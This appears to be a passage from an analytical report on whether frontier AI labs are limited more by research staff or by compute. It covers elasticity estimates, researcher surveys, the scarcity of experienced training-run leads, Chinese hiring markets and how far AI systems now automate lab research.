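The data cover DeepMind from 2014, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023, all through 2024. Whitfill and Wu report 27 observations, each for one lab in one year, although the dates they give add up to only 25. They took head counts from the data company PitchBook, training compute from Epoch AI and the price of compute from GPU rental rates. They also repeated the analysis with parts of the data left out or measured differently.

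| Version | Elasticity with raw compute | Elasticity with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute price calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Relative wages predicted from local pay | 2.77 | 0.13 |

An elasticity below zero is impossible in the theory, but the estimate of −0.10 is within the margin of error of zero. Allowing for doubts about the data, the 95 percent interval runs from about 1.3 to 3.9 when the input is raw compute and from −0.9 to 0.7 when it is near-frontier experiments. These ranges don't overlap, so the disagreement comes from the choice of input, and more data of the same kind wouldn't settle it.

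The two versions give different results because operations became much cheaper relative to wages, while near-frontier experiments became more expensive. Experiments became more expensive because frontier models grew so fast. Labs shifted their spending towards compute, which is what one would expect when operations get cheaper if compute can replace staff. But if labs shifted their spending towards experiments even as these became more expensive, they presumably needed them.

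### What each result would mean for a chokepoint

If the elasticity really is 2.58, research staff as a whole are not much of a bottleneck. Under the assumptions of the first table, a lab that lost half of them would need 62 percent more compute to keep up its pace. Anthropic's spending on compute has been growing about fourfold a year, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. At that rate, it grows by 62 percent in just over four months.

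If the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers is zero, compute can't make up for lost staff, so a lab that loses a tenth of its researchers loses a tenth of its research. It also gains nothing by hiring more researchers unless it buys more GPUs for them. Researchers could then stop the work by withholding their labour, and so could a cloud company by withholding chips.

Even if the elasticity $\sigma$ were zero, researchers might not be a chokepoint. A lab that couldn't replace them with compute might still replace them with other people. The elasticity doesn't measure how many others have the skill or how long they would take to become useful.

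### How far to trust the estimates

Whitfill and Wu had almost no data on research compute. They estimated it as one-third of each lab's training compute in every year, because The Information had reported that ratio for OpenAI's spending in 2024. Josh You of Epoch AI has estimated that experiments took about 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute that year, nine times as much as the final training runs. The two figures may be based on different definitions of training.

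If the assumed ratio of research compute to training compute is wrong by the same factor every year, the error is absorbed into the constant and doesn't bias the raw-compute estimate. An error that changes over time does bias it. For example, if wages rose twentyfold relative to compute over the period while research compute tripled relative to training compute, the estimate would be too low by $\ln 3 / \ln 20 \approx 0.37$, which isn't enough to change the conclusion that compute and staff are substitutes.

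The fixed ratio is a much bigger problem for the other version. If research compute is always a third of training compute, $E$ is always $x/3$, and every lab can run the same number of near-frontier experiments every year. The estimate of how labs trade experiments against staff therefore uses data in which the number of experiments never changes. Training compute also appears on both sides of the equation, which helps explain why it accounts for 98 percent of the variation. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate "could be badly wrong".

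The wage data are better but incomplete. Accounts were available for DeepMind up to 2023 and for OpenAI from 2016 to 2018. For other labs and years, Whitfill and Wu used job advertisements, visa records and pay websites, and assumed that salary was 40 percent of total pay. If stock became a larger part of pay as valuations rose, wages increased more than the data show and the true elasticity is lower. The head counts include sales and office staff, and labs probably hired more of these once they had products to sell. If so, compute per researcher rose faster than compute per employee and the true elasticity is higher.

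A further problem is that relative wages and compute per employee both rose over the decade, and labs might have bought more compute simply because larger models kept working better. With only the data from 2020 onwards, the raw-compute estimate falls to 1.49, and the margin of error is too wide to distinguish it from 1. With compute prices calculated differently, it falls to 0.89. Whitfill and Wu describe their results as qualitatively similar in all these tests, but 0.89 is below 1, which would make compute and staff weak complements rather than substitutes.

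The method also assumes that a lab can hire as many people as it likes at the going wage. If suitable researchers were scarce, a lab with money left over would probably spend it on GPUs, even if GPUs were a poor substitute. Its compute per employee would rise along with wages, and the regression would give a high elasticity, which could make researchers seem easy to replace even though they were scarce.

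### Why the top hundred people are invisible

In this production function, a research lead and a recruiter each count as one employee. Suppose a lab with 2,000 staff loses all 20 of its research leads. Its head count falls by 1 percent and, if staff and compute have equal weight, the function gives a loss of about 0.5 percent of the lab's research. The regression couldn't show whether the real loss was 0.5 percent or 50 percent.

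Measuring what the leads are worth would require separate figures for their number and their pay, and years in which their number changed for reasons unrelated to how well the lab was doing. If the world's top hundred people were spread evenly over five labs, each lab would have 20, which is probably smaller than the error in an outside estimate of its head count.

In *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022) studied 136 experiments in computer vision, where computers learn to recognise and locate objects in images. They tried to account for ability by using a neural network to estimate each team's ability from its authors' publication records. Progress rose by about 0.15 to 0.18 percent for each 1 percent increase in compute, and by 0.28 to 0.30 percent for each 1 percent increase in team ability. Their estimates of the elasticity of substitution clustered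 around 1.

That is some evidence that better researchers matter more than a proportional increase in compute. But the neural network was trained to predict citations and journal prestige, which may be weak evidence of whether somebody can take a large RL run to a working model. The experiments also date from 2012 to 2021, when most vision projects used very little compute by today's standards.

A lab's budget can also be used to estimate how much its research effort depends on staff and on compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows that if a lab minimises its costs, 1 percent more of an input raises research effort by 1 percent multiplied by that input's share of spending. In 2025, staff accounted for 25 percent of MiniMax's combined spending on staff and research compute, and 28 percent of Z.ai's. By this rule, 10 percent more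 staff would have raised research effort at either company by between 2 and 3 percent, and 10 percent more compute would have raised it by more than 7 percent.

Besiroglu and colleagues' results imply that a lab should spend only 29 to 44 percent of its budget on compute. The two Chinese companies spent a far larger share, perhaps because language models need more compute than computer vision models did. However, the rule only shows what managers believe about their inputs, and it treats all staff alike.

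### Experiments that could settle it

Cunningham and colleagues call Whitfill and Wu's findings "inconclusive", and this judgement carries some weight because Whitfill and Wu are co-authors of the paper. Their best suggestion is an experiment in which a lab randomly varies how much staff and research compute each team gets. A lab with 40 similar teams could give more people to ten teams, more GPUs to another ten, both to another ten, and neither to the rest. If extra people helped only the teams that also had extra GPUs, staff and compute would be strong complements.

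Such an experiment would be expensive, and it would be hard to keep teams from sharing what they learn. Cunningham and colleagues suggest saving money by using AI agents in place of the extra people, but the result would be less useful for judging scarcity, because an extra agent may be very different from an extra research lead. To learn about leads, a lab would have to randomise who directs each team and keep everything else the same. Few labs would do that with a run costing hundreds of millions of dollars, but they might with small runs.

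A survey would be much cheaper. Managers would estimate how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with twice both. The third estimate would let an analyst account for duplicated work when interpreting the other two, since doubling both might speed up progress by only 60 percent, for instance.

Doubling an input is a poor way to tell elasticities apart, because the results barely differ. The table again gives staff and compute equal weight and leaves out duplicated work.

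| Elasticity | Research effort with twice the staff | Research effort with a tenth of the staff |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | Up 47% | Down 54% |
| 1 | Up 41% | Down 68% |
| 0.7 | Up 38% | Down 76% |
| 0 | No change | Down 90% |

Managers could probably say whether extra staff would sit idle for lack of GPUs, which would show whether the elasticity is zero. But they can't tell a gain of 41 percent from one of 47 percent. Asking managers about losing nine-tenths of their staff would distinguish the cases better, but hardly anybody has seen that happen, so the answers would be guesses.

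Better data from the labs might help sooner. Cunningham and colleagues want labs to publish staff numbers by seniority and to count researchers and engineers separately, so that economists could treat them as different inputs. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* already includes a snapshot of how the company divides its compute. A series of such snapshots from several labs could replace the assumption of a fixed third.

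### What researchers said in 2022

Researchers have also given their own views on what holds them back. *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) describes the largest survey on the subject, which took place mainly in June 2022. The survey team drew up a list of about 31,000 people in the United States who had published at leading AI conferences and journals or worked in the industry. They received 410 complete responses and 123 partial ones. Two-thirds of those who completed the survey worked at universities.

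Ninety percent of respondents rated "specialized knowledge, talent, or skills" as very or extremely important to their most significant project, compared with 52 percent for "large amounts of compute". This comparison is less informative than it looks because every project needs skill, while many good projects don't need *large amounts* of compute. People can also consider skill essential without finding it hard to get.

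The survey also asked what respondents would do first if their budget doubled, which is closer to what an economist would want to know. About a fifth would buy compute, while 52 percent would hire researchers, programmers or engineers. Respondents also said they rejected or abandoned projects more often because nobody was available to do them than because they lacked compute. In the previous two years, 43 percent had never rejected a project for lack of compute, although 76 percent had at least sometimes revised projects for that reason.

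People who already used a lot of compute worried more about getting enough of it and changed their plans more often when they couldn't. Academics with the largest projects worried most. Frontier researchers use far more compute than nearly anyone in the sample. The highest option was more than 500,000 GPU-hours, and so few people chose it that Gelles and colleagues merged it with the next one down for part of their analysis. The main pretraining run of Olmo 3, a model well short of the frontier, took nearly a million GPU-hours.

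Opinions have probably changed since then too. According to a summary by CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that ran the survey, most academics did not see compute as a major reason to leave for industry. Four years later, Zhang Yaqi's article on professors joining AI labs gave compute as the main reason. The survey is good evidence that the wider field was short of people in 2022, but weak evidence about frontier labs in 2026.

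### Better algorithms and the compute behind them

The most recent account from inside a frontier lab is *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), an article by Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, on how labs might measure and limit the pace of AI development. Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in model capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than $10^{26}$ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) relays a clarification that this total includes reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, is $5 \times 10^{26}$ operations.

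This sounds like strong support for the talent thesis, since people invent algorithms, but Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Both can be true if a lab uses most of its research compute to look for better algorithms. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, so Olmo 3's main run, which cost about $2 million, took about $10^{24}$ operations. At the same rate, $10^{26}$ operations would cost about $185 million, less than 5 percent of what Epoch AI estimates Anthropic spent on research compute in 2025.

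Epoch AI defines algorithmic progress as a reduction in the compute needed to reach a given level of capability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) puts many tests on one scale to compare models that were never evaluated on the same test. It estimates that the compute needed for a given level falls about sixfold a year. Matching a model trained with $10^{26}$ operations would therefore take about $1.7 \times 10^{25}$ operations a year later.

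Other estimates vary widely. An earlier study of pretraining found that algorithmic efficiency tripled each year from 2012 to 2023. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates a yearly gain of 16 to 60 times from 2023 to 2025, based on the model that had reached each capability level with the least compute so far. This measures how little compute followers need to catch up, and part of the gain may come from distillation.

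Whether algorithms have "dominated" depends on the estimate. Cunningham and colleagues cite a finding that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms would account for about 42 percent of the combined growth if efficiency triples each year, and about 54 percent if it rises sixfold. Kaplan's judgement deserves more weight than these percentages because he can see how much compute Anthropic's models used, which outsiders have typically overestimated.

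Even if algorithms did dominate, the credit wouldn't necessarily belong to the researchers. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that a lab needs both ideas and the GPUs to test them. Taking away either would stop progress, so one could give either of them all the credit.

Compute can explain most of a speed-up in research even when staff matter slightly more at the margin. Tadepalli uses Ryan Greenblatt's formula, in which progress is proportional to labour$^{0.55}$ × compute$^{0.45}$. If a lab doubles its research staff in a year and quadruples its research compute, progress becomes about 2.7 times as fast, and compute accounts for 62 percent of the increase on a logarithmic scale. Yet losing a tenth of the staff would slow the lab by 5.6 percent, while losing a tenth of the compute would slow it by 4.6 percent. The exponents are rough guesses,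 and the formula assumes an elasticity of substitution of exactly 1.

Some algorithms depend more on compute than others because they show their full benefit only in large runs, as with some of the RL methods that Khatri and colleagues compared. Davidson (2026) calls these algorithms scale-dependent in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*. Epoch AI estimates that the gain from the transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models, is 10 to 50 times at large scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* raises the possibility that past algorithms would have improved more slowly if companies had built fewer data centres, which is almost certainly true of scale-dependent ones.

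Some of the researchers' and engineers' work also doesn't show up in figures for compute growth. Keeping GPUs busy gets harder as clusters grow, so labs need new software just to use the same share of each chip's capacity. As *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out, an outsider would see a larger training run at the same efficiency and attribute the whole gain to compute. Such work is easier to see in DeepSeek's V3. Export controls limited the company's access to the best chips, but its final run took only 2.8 million GPU-hours, which would cost less than $6 million at $2 an hour.

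A production function also takes staff ability as given. But research leads gain much of their skill by running large experiments, so some of the output that a regression attributes to a lab's researchers today may come from the compute they had a few years ago.

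## Testing whether compute concentration makes experienced researchers scarce

The illusion thesis is the strongest version of the idea that whoever pays for large runs also determines how many research leads there are. It holds that people learn to lead a large run mainly by working on large runs. Few firms can afford these runs, and each one lets only a few people make the main decisions. The number of experienced leads therefore depends on how many of these positions have existed, however many people have the ability. If 500 people have ever held one, there are 500 experienced leads, whether 1,000 or 100,000 people could do the job. Head counts and pay could look the same in either case.

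### What people learn on large clusters

Chinese recruiters and employers value cluster experience highly. *清华博士生被劝弃学入职* (饶, 2026), an article on how companies court doctoral students, quotes Gao Daiheng, a former Alibaba researcher, as saying there is an "especially large" shortage of people who have trained models on a thousand or ten thousand chips. A graduate with 11 job offers told 饶 that interviewers ask what went wrong in training and how the candidate fixed it. Candidates who have published papers but can't explain such details lose out to good engineers.

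The standard for experience has risen with the size of the clusters. By 2024 Liu Yu, then at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, had trained models on more than 4,000 GPUs, when experience with even a thousand was rare. When Liu left to found a company, so many investors came that Liu turned most of them away, according to 华尔街见闻. Employers now prize experience with ten thousand chips, which only a few large companies and top labs can offer. The hardware has changed more in two years than researchers' ability can have.

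Some of what they learn is hard to find in papers, such as how to choose an optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters during training. An industry source says in 雷峰网's *独家丨BAT 天价挖 Gemini 大牛，可惜都挖错了* that an optimiser may work well in theory, but a team may have to complete a full run to find out when to use it and how to tune it. Working at a lab that does such runs isn't enough to learn this. Several Chinese companies hired people from Google's Gemini team and then found that some had managed staff or worked on peripheral parts of training.

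Researchers also get very different amounts of practice. In 李's (2026) interviews for *国产大模型的黄仁勋变量*, a researcher at a large Chinese company described having more than a thousand chips at peak times. Another, at an independent lab, could spend half a day trying to get one or two servers for an experiment. The second researcher thought ten times the chips would mean ten times the room for trial and error.

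Recipes let people skip some of this practice. 华尔街见闻 reports that Cheng Yean, a core contributor to Z.ai's GLM-4.5, joined Moonshot in 2026 and worked on training Kimi K3 for coding, one of Z.ai's strengths. Cheng's new colleagues presumably learned methods that Z.ai had paid to discover. The number of runs therefore doesn't strictly limit how many people can learn a method, although knowing a recipe doesn't mean someone can find the next one.

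Newcomers with access to a cluster may not need very long to become experienced. In *字节跳动扩招算力人才*, Liu Quan, a chief technology officer at a subsidiary of the Chinese company iFlytek, told 吕 (2026) that new graduates often need one to two years, or longer, to build up training experience. Liu was talking about engineers who work on complex training jobs, so learning to lead one probably takes longer.

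### How many organisations do large runs

A cluster of 100,000 GPUs costs $3–5 billion, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on national AI capability. The paper describes a cluster of this size as the working unit of frontier compute in 2026 and forecasts that single training runs will cost more than $1 billion by 2027.

By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models that took at least $10^{25}$ operations to train. They came from 12 organisations, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had built 19 of them. Another 22 models might have passed the threshold. Where Epoch AI inferred compute from test scores, its estimates were typically wrong by a factor of about two, so some models close to the threshold may be misclassified.

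These 12 organisations are a poor guide to where people can learn the job. One of them, Inflection, had already lost nearly all its staff to Microsoft. DeepSeek isn't among them, because R1 took too little compute to meet the threshold. Its staff therefore learned to build a near-frontier model on smaller runs, which weakens the claim that people can learn to lead only on the very largest runs.

In China the number of organisations has fallen. More than a hundred large models appeared there in the rush after ChatGPT. ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026) reports a recruiter's estimate that by late 2026 only about a dozen companies could still sustain heavy spending on pretraining. That left a researcher who wanted to lead a large pretraining run in China with about a dozen possible employers.

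Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 models worldwide above $10^{26}$ operations by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80, and more than 200 by 2030. The middle projection now looks too high. It assumed that the largest run would keep growing 4.6-fold a year. At that rate, the record would have risen from Grok 4's $5 \times 10^{26}$ operations in July 2025 to about $2.3 \times 10^{27}$ a year later. But Grok 4 is still the largest run Epoch AI lists, and Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than $10^{26}$ operations. Labs may have done larger runs without announcing them.

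Slower growth in very large runs has two opposite effects on the illusion thesis. There are fewer places on such runs than forecasters expected, but a lab can also reach the frontier with a smaller run than they expected. Many large companies could pay for a run of $10^{26}$ operations, which would cost roughly $185 million, but few of them could also pay for the experiments that come before it.

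Developers can rent hardware instead of owning it. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, but Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of theirs. A newcomer could in principle do the same, but it would have to outbid them. xAI, for example, rented its whole Colossus 1 data centre, equivalent to about 300,000 of Nvidia's H100 GPUs, to Anthropic, which already had experienced research leads. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that Anthropic will pay up to $15 billion a year for this and part of a second site.

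### How many new leads the runs produce

The number of people who lead a large run for the first time each year is

$$\text{new leads} = N \times L \times (1 - h)$$

$N$ is the number of large runs in a year, and $L$ is the number of lead roles on each run. $h$ is the share of those roles that go to people who have led a large run before.

Estimates of $N$ differ by a factor of two, even though they use the same database. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts a median of 14 to 16 models a year within a factor of ten of the largest run, with a 90 percent interval from 6 to 35. Epoch AI's middle scenario has 11 such models in 2030 after growth of 11 percent a year, which implies about seven in 2026. The table also relies on two guesses, that each run has ten leading places and that experienced people fill 70 percent of them at first.

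| Case | Runs | Leading places | Filled by experienced leads | New leads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's middle scenario | 7 | 70 | 49 | 21 |
| Kumar and Manning's median | 15 | 150 | 105 | 45 |
| Runs double, with experienced leads to spare | 30 | 300 | 210 | 90 |
| Runs double, with experienced leads all busy | 30 | 300 | 105 | 195 |

With 15 runs, 45 people a year would get their first chance to lead. American universities alone awarded about 33 times that many doctorates in computer science in 2022. Most of those graduates may be unsuited to the job, but companies would have too few places to find out by trying them.

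Doubling the number of runs to 30 could more than quadruple the number of new leads. If the 105 experienced people are already busy, they can fill only 105 of the 300 places, and newcomers must fill the other 195. By the following year, 300 people would have led a large run, so if the number of runs stayed at 30, companies could fill every place without newcomers. A shortage of this kind ends soon after the number of runs stops growing, unless the runs also become so much larger that earlier experience loses its value.

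The counts leave out much of the experience people get from RL training. Epoch AI treats DeepSeek's V3 and R1 as one model because R1 is V3 with further training, but that training also needed people to lead it. Chinese developers have cut the time between releases from 4.5–6 months to 3.5 months, according to *AI人才3次大迁徙* (徐, 2026). The supply of RL leads may therefore be growing faster than the supply of people who have led pretraining.

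### Judgement, wasted compute and inventive small labs

People with equal access to compute may still differ in how well they choose experiments. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) estimates how efficiently different developers turn compute into performance. DeepSeek was 2.3 times as efficient as small developers, and Microsoft was 60.5 times as efficient. Microsoft's figure may be largely due to its small Phi models, whose training data included text generated by larger models. Training compute varied much more than efficiency did, with models at the 95th percentile using 1,321 times as much as those at the 5th.

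This comparison understates the importance of efficiency among the leading labs, whose budgets differ by far less than a factor of a thousand. A lab that is 2.3 times as efficient as its rival gets as much from $2 billion of compute as the rival does from $4.6 billion. Know-how evidently matters, but a few people's judgement may account for only part of the difference in efficiency, because data and software also affect it. Efficiency also varied a good deal between models from the same developer, which is surprising if the same few people reliably make good choices.

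Some organisations with plenty of compute have also done badly. ByteDance put Zhu Wenjia, an experienced specialist in search and recommendation algorithms, in charge of its model division, then brought in Wu Yonghui, who had worked on Gemini at Google DeepMind. According to 华尔街见闻, Zhu had never really trained a large model. An able person with a cluster may therefore not be enough, but this case still fits the illusion thesis because Zhu lacked experience. Meta is harder to reconcile with the thesis, because it fell behind in 2025 even though it had already trained a version of Llama 3.1 with about as much compute as Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4o. Meta had the hardware and had given people the experience, so it must have lacked something else, unless too many of those people had left.

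DeepSeek presents the opposite problem, since it invented important methods with much less compute than the leading American labs. Its multi-head latent attention (MLA) compresses what a model stores about earlier words, so long texts take less memory. GRPO, its RL method, has a model answer the same question several times and compares each answer's score with the average, which removes the need for a second large model to estimate how well the first should do. Epoch AI sees both as signs of great research taste.

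MLA and GRPO show that people can learn to do original work without the largest clusters. That counts against a strict version of the illusion thesis, in which only the biggest runs teach anything important. But DeepSeek inherited its parent hedge fund's cluster, which was far larger than a university could usually offer. Its success is what one would expect if many able people could do this work given a reasonably large cluster, but it doesn't show that the same people could lead a run a hundred times the size.

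### What happens when compute changes hands

The talent thesis and the illusion thesis lead to different predictions when a company enters with a large new cluster, or when outsiders get access to one.

| Event | What to measure | If ability is rare | If only access is rare |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new owner enters | Pay | Rises and stays high | Rises, then eases as newcomers gain experience |
| | Number of leads | Hardly changes | Grows with the number of places |
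| | Catch-up time | Short only if the owner hires existing leads | Short even with newcomers, after a run or two |
| Outsiders get compute | Pay | Hardly changes | Falls once labs can hire the outsiders |
| | Number of leads | A few more | Many more |
| | Catch-up time | Many years | A few years |

Pay has risen when new employers began competing for researchers, as both theses predict. In late 2025, a big technology company offered triple salaries to core engineers at leading Chinese model start-ups, and the start-ups had to raise pay to around 10 million yuan a year to keep them, ChinaTechNews reports. A year later, recruiters thought offers below 20 million yuan were too low for senior DeepSeek researchers. Pay hasn't eased yet, but if newcomers need one to two years to gain experience, those who started in late 2025 are only now becoming useful, and companies' budgets have kept growing.

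Alibaba provides some of the best evidence on the number of leads. A headhunter told 徐 that the company had developed most of its model researchers from new graduates and existing staff. From 2023 to 2025 it hired very few experienced outsiders, apart from a group from the start-up 01.AI. Yet by mid-2023 ByteDance was asking recruiters specifically for people from Alibaba's model team. Alibaba had enough compute and produced researchers its rivals wanted, much as the illusion thesis predicts. But it could choose among China's best graduates, so its experience doesn't show how many other people could have done the job.

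Catch-up times also give the illusion thesis some support. DeepSeek took ten months less than xAI to get near the frontier, even though xAI had more experienced founders and far more compute. The comparison is rough because DeepSeek started with a cluster and xAI got somewhat closer to the frontier.

The theses also differ on what should happen when companies give up pretraining. If able people are the main limit, the remaining labs should quickly hire anyone good. That is what happened after Baidu shifted its attention to applications in October 2023. The headhunter Zhao Jie estimated that rivals hired 70 to 80 percent of its pretraining staff.

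By August 2026, Baichuan had abandoned general models for medical ones, and 01.AI had moved most of its training staff into a joint laboratory with Alibaba Cloud. Zhao told 徐 that demand for pretraining staff was 30 to 40 percent below its peak, and that core researchers at labs such as DeepSeek would find few better openings elsewhere. Some researchers in their thirties were going back to universities and public institutes. Employers increasingly prefer people in their twenties, which may explain part of this. But some experienced people now seem to have trouble finding work that uses their skills, even while pay at the top is still rising.

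Comparing skills also tests the illusion thesis. If limited access makes a skill scarce, skills that people can practise cheaply should lose their premium first. *AI人才市场两极分化* (奇帆商业, 2026) reports that this has happened to writing prompts and building simple AI agents, which anyone can practise through a paid service. Meanwhile, Yao Xingcheng, who led language-model pretraining at Tencent, moved to Thinking Machines Lab, reportedly for clearly more than a Tencent package worth tens of millions of yuan. However, engineers who install AI systems inside customers' businesses have also become more expensive, and they need access to customers rather than a cluster. Experience may therefore command a premium wherever few people get the chance to acquire it, whether the barrier is compute or something else.

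China's chip shortage will provide another test. A server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips cost more than 20 million yuan there in November 2026, five times the price at the start of the year, and new American rules restrict access to chips in some data centres abroad. Large companies have reserves, but an independent lab may have to use all its compute on one run. A researcher told 李 that a failed run would set such a lab back because it couldn't easily try several approaches at once. If access to compute is what limits the supply of leads, independent labs should produce fewer new ones than large companies over the next two years, even if they hire equally good graduates.

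A public or donated cluster would allow a cleaner comparison. Its operators could track applicants who narrowly won or narrowly missed a large allocation, and count how many in each group were leading large runs three years later. The two groups should be about equally able at the start, so a large difference would show that access matters a lot, provided the allocations were big enough for researchers to learn things they couldn't learn from smaller runs.

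### Scarcity that the owners of compute create

Even if access to compute explains the whole shortage, "illusion" may be the wrong word for it. That word would fit if an employer could replace a lead next month with someone just as good and hadn't noticed. But the shortage is real if no such person is ready, even if thousands could have been ready had companies trained them, because a lab that loses its leads needs people who already have the right experience to finish its training run.

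The cause of the scarcity hardly affects researchers' bargaining power this month, but it affects how long that power lasts. A lab may never find good replacements if very few people have the ability, but if the owners of compute created the shortage by giving few people practice, they can end it by training more. That might take a year or two for engineers and longer for leads, and they can start before anyone threatens to leave. ByteDance's second teams already serve this purpose.

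Concentration also limits how much leads can gain from being hard to replace, because they need somebody else's cluster to use their skills. Suppose that ten leads threaten to leave a lab together, and that replacing them would cost it $300 million in delays. If no rival wants them and each could earn $1 million in another field, both sides gain from any total settlement between $10 million and $300 million. If a rival offers each of them $15 million, the least they should accept rises to $150 million, even though they are no harder to replace.

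Owners therefore have reasons both to spread experience and to restrict it. A Silicon Valley researcher told 雷峰网 that Google deliberately keeps its most important pretraining staff in DeepMind's British office, where rivals are less likely to notice them. If so, Google's methods are harder to copy, but the company depends more on a small group in one place. Training a second group elsewhere would make Google less vulnerable to a walkout, but would also give rivals more people to hire.

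Leads also have some control over this, since they do much of the teaching. A lead who trains a capable deputy helps the lab but weakens their own threat to leave, because the lab would lose less if they left. A group that wanted to keep its bargaining power could refuse to write down its methods or to let junior colleagues make important decisions, but its employer would probably notice.

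## Allowing for AI systems that do research work

AI systems now write most of the leading labs' code and do a growing share of their other research work. The next deputy a lead trains may be an AI system, and a lab might one day replace a lead without finding another person who can do the job. Head counts, pay and replacement times all depend on which tasks still need people. That has changed a great deal in two years, so any estimate of scarcity needs a date.

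### Coding, experiments, choices and judgement

AI has gone furthest in coding. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that Claude had written more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024. AI also writes most of Google's production code, but Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reported that about 88 percent of code changes there still needed a person to steer or contribute. An AI system can write all the code for a change while an engineer decides what to change and corrects the result, so the share of code it writes overstates the share of the work it does.

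Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated what eight times the code means for a researcher's whole output. If coding used to take a fraction $\beta$ of a researcher's time and code output rises $M$-fold, the simplest version of the calculation gives

$$U = M^{\beta}$$

where $U$ is the rise in total output. With half the time spent on coding, $U = \sqrt{8} \approx 2.8$. The result hardly depends on how well code can substitute for other work. If it substitutes badly, code output could have risen eightfold only if AI made coding enormously faster, which would free a lot of time for everything else. If it substitutes well, researchers would now spend nearly all their time coding, and a smaller speed-up would be enough to explain the extra code. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5, a little lower because AI probably speeds up unimportant code the most.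 If AI also uses 1.8 times as many lines to do the same job, the estimate falls to about 2.

AI systems can also run experiments well when someone else sets the goal. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast by April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

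In a second, more open-ended Anthropic experiment, Claude agents investigated whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They recovered 97 percent of the performance that weak supervision normally loses, while two human researchers had recovered 23 percent in about a week. The agents designed every experiment themselves over 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of compute. But people chose the problem and the scoring method, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. Predicting which small results will hold at large scale is one of a research lead's main jobs, and the agents' success on small models did not remove the need for it.

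In July 2026 Noam Brown, a senior researcher at OpenAI, told The Information that GPT-5.6 would be a better choice than a human research intern for most tasks. This was one employee's preference, not a measured comparison. Two months later, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an automated research intern, a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays per workday of human labour. However, more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they completed successfully needed at least one human intervention.

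There is less evidence that AI can choose what to try. OpenAI found that high-level planning made up a minimal share of its agents' output, but that share is a poor measure of how much planning they do, because a plan takes far fewer words than the code that carries it out. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had gone off course and had various models propose a next step. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session had turned out, rated Opus 4.5's suggestion above the researcher's choice 51 percent of the time, and Mythos Preview's 64 percent.

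Anthropic points out that these were moments where the person had chosen badly, so 64 percent doesn't mean that the model has better judgement than researchers. The improvement over five months is more informative, though with 129 cases each percentage has a margin of error of about eight points. Choosing the next step in a debugging session is also a much smaller decision than choosing which idea gets a thousand GPUs.

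Judging results seems to be the part of research that depends most on people. Anthropic says humans are still better at deciding which results to trust and when an approach is a dead end. Its automated code reviewer would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website, but finding a bug is easier than knowing whether to continue a large run. METR examined Anthropic's research from the inside and, according to Globaia's summary, similarly found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described "signs of life".

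### How much faster the labs are working

METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. It estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and that AI accounted for roughly 80 percent of the acceleration by October. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on the method used to analyse the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when other labs' models are included.

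Outsiders can't check much of this. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Tadepalli also disputes the 80 percent figure for AI's share of the acceleration. Anthropic had good reason to expand its research compute as AI made its researchers more productive, and allowing for that expansion reduces AI's share to less than half.

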